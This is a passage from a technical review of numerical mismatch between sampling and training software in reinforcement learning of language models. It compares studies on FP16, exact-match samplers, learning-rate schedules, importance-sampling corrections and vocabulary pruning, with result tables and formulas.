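| Bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
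| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 66,000 |

In FP16, both orders of addition in the earlier example give 1.0059. However, FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

Qi and colleagues first compared the two programs' probabilities for responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With FP16, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller. They then trained this model on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which it had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. Where the table has two figures, they come from two training libraries.

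| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with token-level truncation, BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with response-level masking, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance ratios, FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. FP16 also helped in tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model from the Llama family.

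Switching formats changes both the mismatch and the gradient calculation, so these runs alone can't show which of the two matters. Qi and colleagues also tested BF16 in the trainer with 32-bit numbers in the sampler. Training became fully stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long. Coarse rounding in the gradient calculation was therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

### Training with no mismatch

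The most direct test removes the mismatch and leaves the number format unchanged. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact for this purpose, a sampling program whose probabilities match those of FSDP bit for bit. VeXact shares its kernels with the trainer and fixes the order of every sum, whatever the batch size.

They first used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes one update per batch, so old samples can't contribute to a collapse. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the run with vLLM improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

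GRPO makes several updates per batch, so it needs each token's probability at sampling time for the importance ratio. The trainer can recalculate this probability, which hides the mismatch, or use the value the sampler recorded, which makes the mismatch look like a change in the policy. With Qwen3 1.7B, both versions failed. With recalculated probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. With VeXact, it stayed at about 0.93, and runs with two more random seeds supported the same conclusion.

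This is the best evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse on its own. It doesn't show that most collapses have this cause, because the runs covered only mathematics and a few models, and their reported settings include no KL penalty.

The usual monitoring can miss the mismatch. In the run with recalculated probabilities, KL estimates based on the importance ratio stayed close to VeXact's for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in that ratio came from the trainer, so the estimates contained no information about the sampler. Developers have to record the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities to detect the mismatch.

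In the same paper, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage during the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, compared with none under VeXact. This result is harder to interpret because the zero is surprising. Tokens share weights, so raising one token's probability can lower another's even in exact arithmetic.

### A mismatch that grows during training

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3 4B Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and one update per batch. At a learning rate of 0.000001, validation accuracy collapsed near step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise sharply. The sampler always had the latest weights, so old samples can't explain the rise. The gradients had also been growing, which they took as a sign of increasing noise.

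In this setting, token-level truncation prevented the collapse. The other importance-sampling corrections only delayed it, and most of those runs ended up worse than the uncorrected one.

A learning rate of 0.0000001 kept the mismatch low, and the run took a different course, improving suddenly at around step 1,500. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this run wasn't just a slower version of the first. But reaching that step without collapsing is weak evidence of stability, because Adam can move a weight only half as far in 1,500 steps at the lower rate as in 300 steps at the higher one.

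They also give a theoretical reason for lowering the learning rate. A rate ten times lower cuts the expected progress per step tenfold but the damage from random noise a hundredfold, because progress scales with the rate and noise damage with its square. But the main effect of a systematic bias also scales with the rate, so a lower rate doesn't reduce it relative to progress. If lower rates do prevent collapse, it is probably because they reduce noise or the feedback from one update to the next.

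Training at the low rate throughout would waste time early on, when the higher rate is safe, so Zhang and colleagues use the length of the model's answers as a warning. At around step 100, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Their schedule halves the learning rate at a regular interval, about 1.8 times the step number of this jump, until it reaches a tenth of the starting rate.

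| Model | Length jump | Halving period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | Step 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| | | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 steps | Collapsed later |
| Qwen3 8B Base | Step 90 | 160 steps | Best of three periods |
| | | 204 steps | AIME 2024 accuracy declined |

The factor of 1.8 comes from three periods on each of two related models, so it may not suit other models. The warning came well before the collapse, which is useful, but a jump in length isn't necessarily a fault, because models often need longer answers to solve harder problems.

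The optimisation account and the VeXact results are compatible. Rounding causes the initial error, and the size and noise of the updates affect whether training makes it worse. Why the mismatch grows is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training reaches weights at which the model magnifies rounding errors, but they leave the question open. Li, Zhou and Lan found no such growth with an FP8 sampler, where the rounding error stayed at about 0.02 nats per token. But they kept their runs to 40 steps to avoid a collapse, so the growth may come later.

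### Is FP16 enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tried FP16, and their run collapsed much as it had with BF16. The learning-rate schedule then stabilised it. The collapse with FP16 contradicts Qi and colleagues' claim that changing the format solves the problem, at least as a general rule.

The two experiments differ in the model, the data and the number of updates per batch, any of which could matter. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify whether they switched both programs to FP16. If only the trainer changed, the sampler would still have rounded coarsely and much of the mismatch would have remained. Their result therefore shows that an FP16 run can collapse, but not that a run with a very small mismatch would.

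Yu, Zhao and colleagues later found little benefit from FP16 on mixture-of-experts models. They trained three such models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three random seeds each. With FP16, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 0.03, 0.24 and 0.27 points, less than the variation between seeds. FP16 may have helped so little because finer rounding doesn't guarantee that both programs activate the same sub-networks. But the uncorrected models all finished above their starting scores, so the comparison doesn't test whether FP16 prevents a collapse.

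FP16 therefore seems sensible to try first, since it takes little effort and clearly shrinks the mismatch in ordinary models. However, it does not guarantee stability.

### The trainer's policy and the deployed one

Users receive answers from the sampling software, not the trainer. Qi and colleagues had already noted that the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, develop this into an argument about the objective itself. With J for average reward, π for the trainer's policy and μ for the sampler's, they split the deployed policy's improvement at update k into three parts:

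$$J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\mu_k) = \big[J(\mu_{k+1}) - J(\pi_{k+1})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k)\big] + \big[J(\pi_k) - J(\mu_k)\big].$$

Suppose an update raises the trainer's policy from 60% to 62% correct, while the deployed policy falls from 59% to 58%. The deployed policy's change of −1 point is the sum of −4 from the gap between the two policies after the update (58 − 62), +2 from the trainer's improvement (62 − 60) and +1 from the gap before the update (60 − 59). Ordinary training optimises only the trainer's improvement.

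Their method, MIPU, first makes an update with token-level truncation and copies the new weights to the sampler. The sampler then answers a set of validation prompts. If the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones is noticeably higher in the trainer than in the sampler, the improvement may not have carried over to the sampler, so the software restores the previous weights.

Liang and colleagues tested MIPU with FP8 sampling, which makes the mismatch larger. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

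| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Stable to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | No |
| Masking | 63.4% | 51.7% | No |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% | No |
| MIPU | 66.7% | 54.0% | Yes |

Learning-rate decay improved both scores but didn't keep either run stable, so it may not be enough when the mismatch is large. MIPU's stability doesn't come simply from making fewer updates, because a control that rejected 67.0% of updates at random still collapsed, while MIPU's check rejected only 53.5%. But without truncation, the check scored only 62.8% on the larger model, below plain GRPO.

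The check also doesn't measure whether the new deployed policy is better than the old one, which is what matters according to the argument. The software already has rewards for the validation answers, so it could compare the two policies' average rewards directly, although the difference after a single update would often be too small to distinguish from noise.

For a model with fixed weights, the gap between the sampling and training policies can be small. When Qi and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in three formats, it scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit. They attribute the lower final scores of their best BF16 run partly to the deployment gap, but slow learning under masking could also explain them. Their argument is sound in principle, but it matters most when the sampler uses a much coarser format than the trainer.

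### Truncation and masking

Studies disagree about which corrections for the mismatch prevent collapse. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, training collapsed with token-level truncation but not with response-level masking. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, token-level truncation was the only correction that prevented collapse. The results may differ partly because Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch and Zhang and colleagues made one. Using VeXact as the standard, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that results came closest to those of mismatch-free training when each token's ratio was capped at 2 and responses with too large a total mismatch were discarded.

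Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared the corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. They also introduced one of their own, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which lowers the cap as the trainer's probability p for the token rises:

$$\text{cap} = 1 + 2.3\,(1 - p).$$

The cap is 3.07 at a token probability of 10%, 2.15 at 50% and 1.02 at 99%. The idea is that the same rounding error changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token, so a fixed cap mainly cuts the weights of unlikely tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks and three seeds.

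| Correction | Qwen1.5 MoE | DeepSeek V2 Lite | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token truncation | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token masking | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Response truncation | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Response masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS had the best average on every model, but it beat token masking by less than a point, which is similar to the variation between seeds.

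Small changes to a correction can do more harm than the mismatch itself. On the Qwen1.5 model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS but lowered average accuracy to 8.9%. Raising very small weights as well as capping large ones lowered it to 6.0%. The model scored 28.9% before any reinforcement learning. Developers who add a correction should therefore compare the results with those of an uncorrected run. Some corrections also need an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25% to the computation needed for training.

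### Removing rare tokens

Li, Xu and colleagues avoid the most vulnerable tokens. Their method, dynamic vocabulary pruning, removes any token whose probability is less than about 0.0000023 times that of the most likely token. The sampling and training programs both do this at every position and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Such tokens matter because responses are long. If the removed tokens have a combined probability of only 0.01% at each position, a 5,000-token response still has a 39% chance of containing at least one of them. Pruning slightly changes the policy, and therefore the objective that training optimises. The sampler and the trainer can also remove different tokens. If the sampler picks a token that the trainer has removed, the response's ratio is zero and the response has no effect on the update.

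The theory doesn't justify such a low threshold. A token with a probability of 0.1% usually survives pruning, even though the upper bound on its mismatch, 2ε(1 − p), is 99.9% of the maximum. If pruning works, the more likely reason is that extremely rare tokens have unusually large errors or send the response in a strange direction. Li, Xu and colleagues report stable training and better results than standard baselines on mathematics problems.

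### Rounding errors and old weights need different corrections

Developers often let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer moves on, because waiting for each update would leave GPUs idle. Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources of mismatch by having the trainer also calculate each token's probability with the old weights. That probability differs from the sampler's because of rounding, and from the trainer's current probability because of the newer weights.

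They compared truncated importance ratios with *score centring*, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in September 2026. At each position, this method subtracts the average gradient of the log-probability under the sampler's distribution, which cancels the drift. In the two-token example, it would subtract the spurious 0.1. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B on arithmetic puzzles after 40 steps.

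| Correction | FP8 sampler | Sampler with the initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either source of mismatch reached 46.5%, so score centring fully made up for the rounding errors. Score centring did much worse with old weights. The rounding error stays about the same size, while the error from old weights grows with every update and biases the next one. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore recommend centring for rounding errors and clipped ratios for old weights. They also recommend copying the trainer's weights to the sampler when too few samples carry most of the total importance weight. The runs are too short and the model too small to show how this works over thousands of steps.

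### What carries over to preference training

These experiments all use automatically checked rewards, as does most recent work on instability. The mismatch doesn't depend on the reward, so a policy gradient with a learned reward model has the same kind of bias. Short responses or a KL penalty may again limit the damage. With a learned reward, a fall in the true reward could result from over-optimisation as well as from the mismatch. Recording the trainer–sampler difference alongside the reward would help to tell them apart.

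Offline DPO doesn't have this bias because it doesn't sample responses during training. A mismatch can still occur if a developer calculates the reference model's log-probabilities with the sampling software and the policy's with the trainer. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a total difference of 8.9 nats on long responses with an FP8 sampler. An error of that size on only one response in a pair would change the margin by 0.89 at β = 0.1, more than the margin of 0.6 in the earlier worked example. Errors on the two responses would often partly cancel, but calculating all four log-probabilities with the same program avoids the problem.
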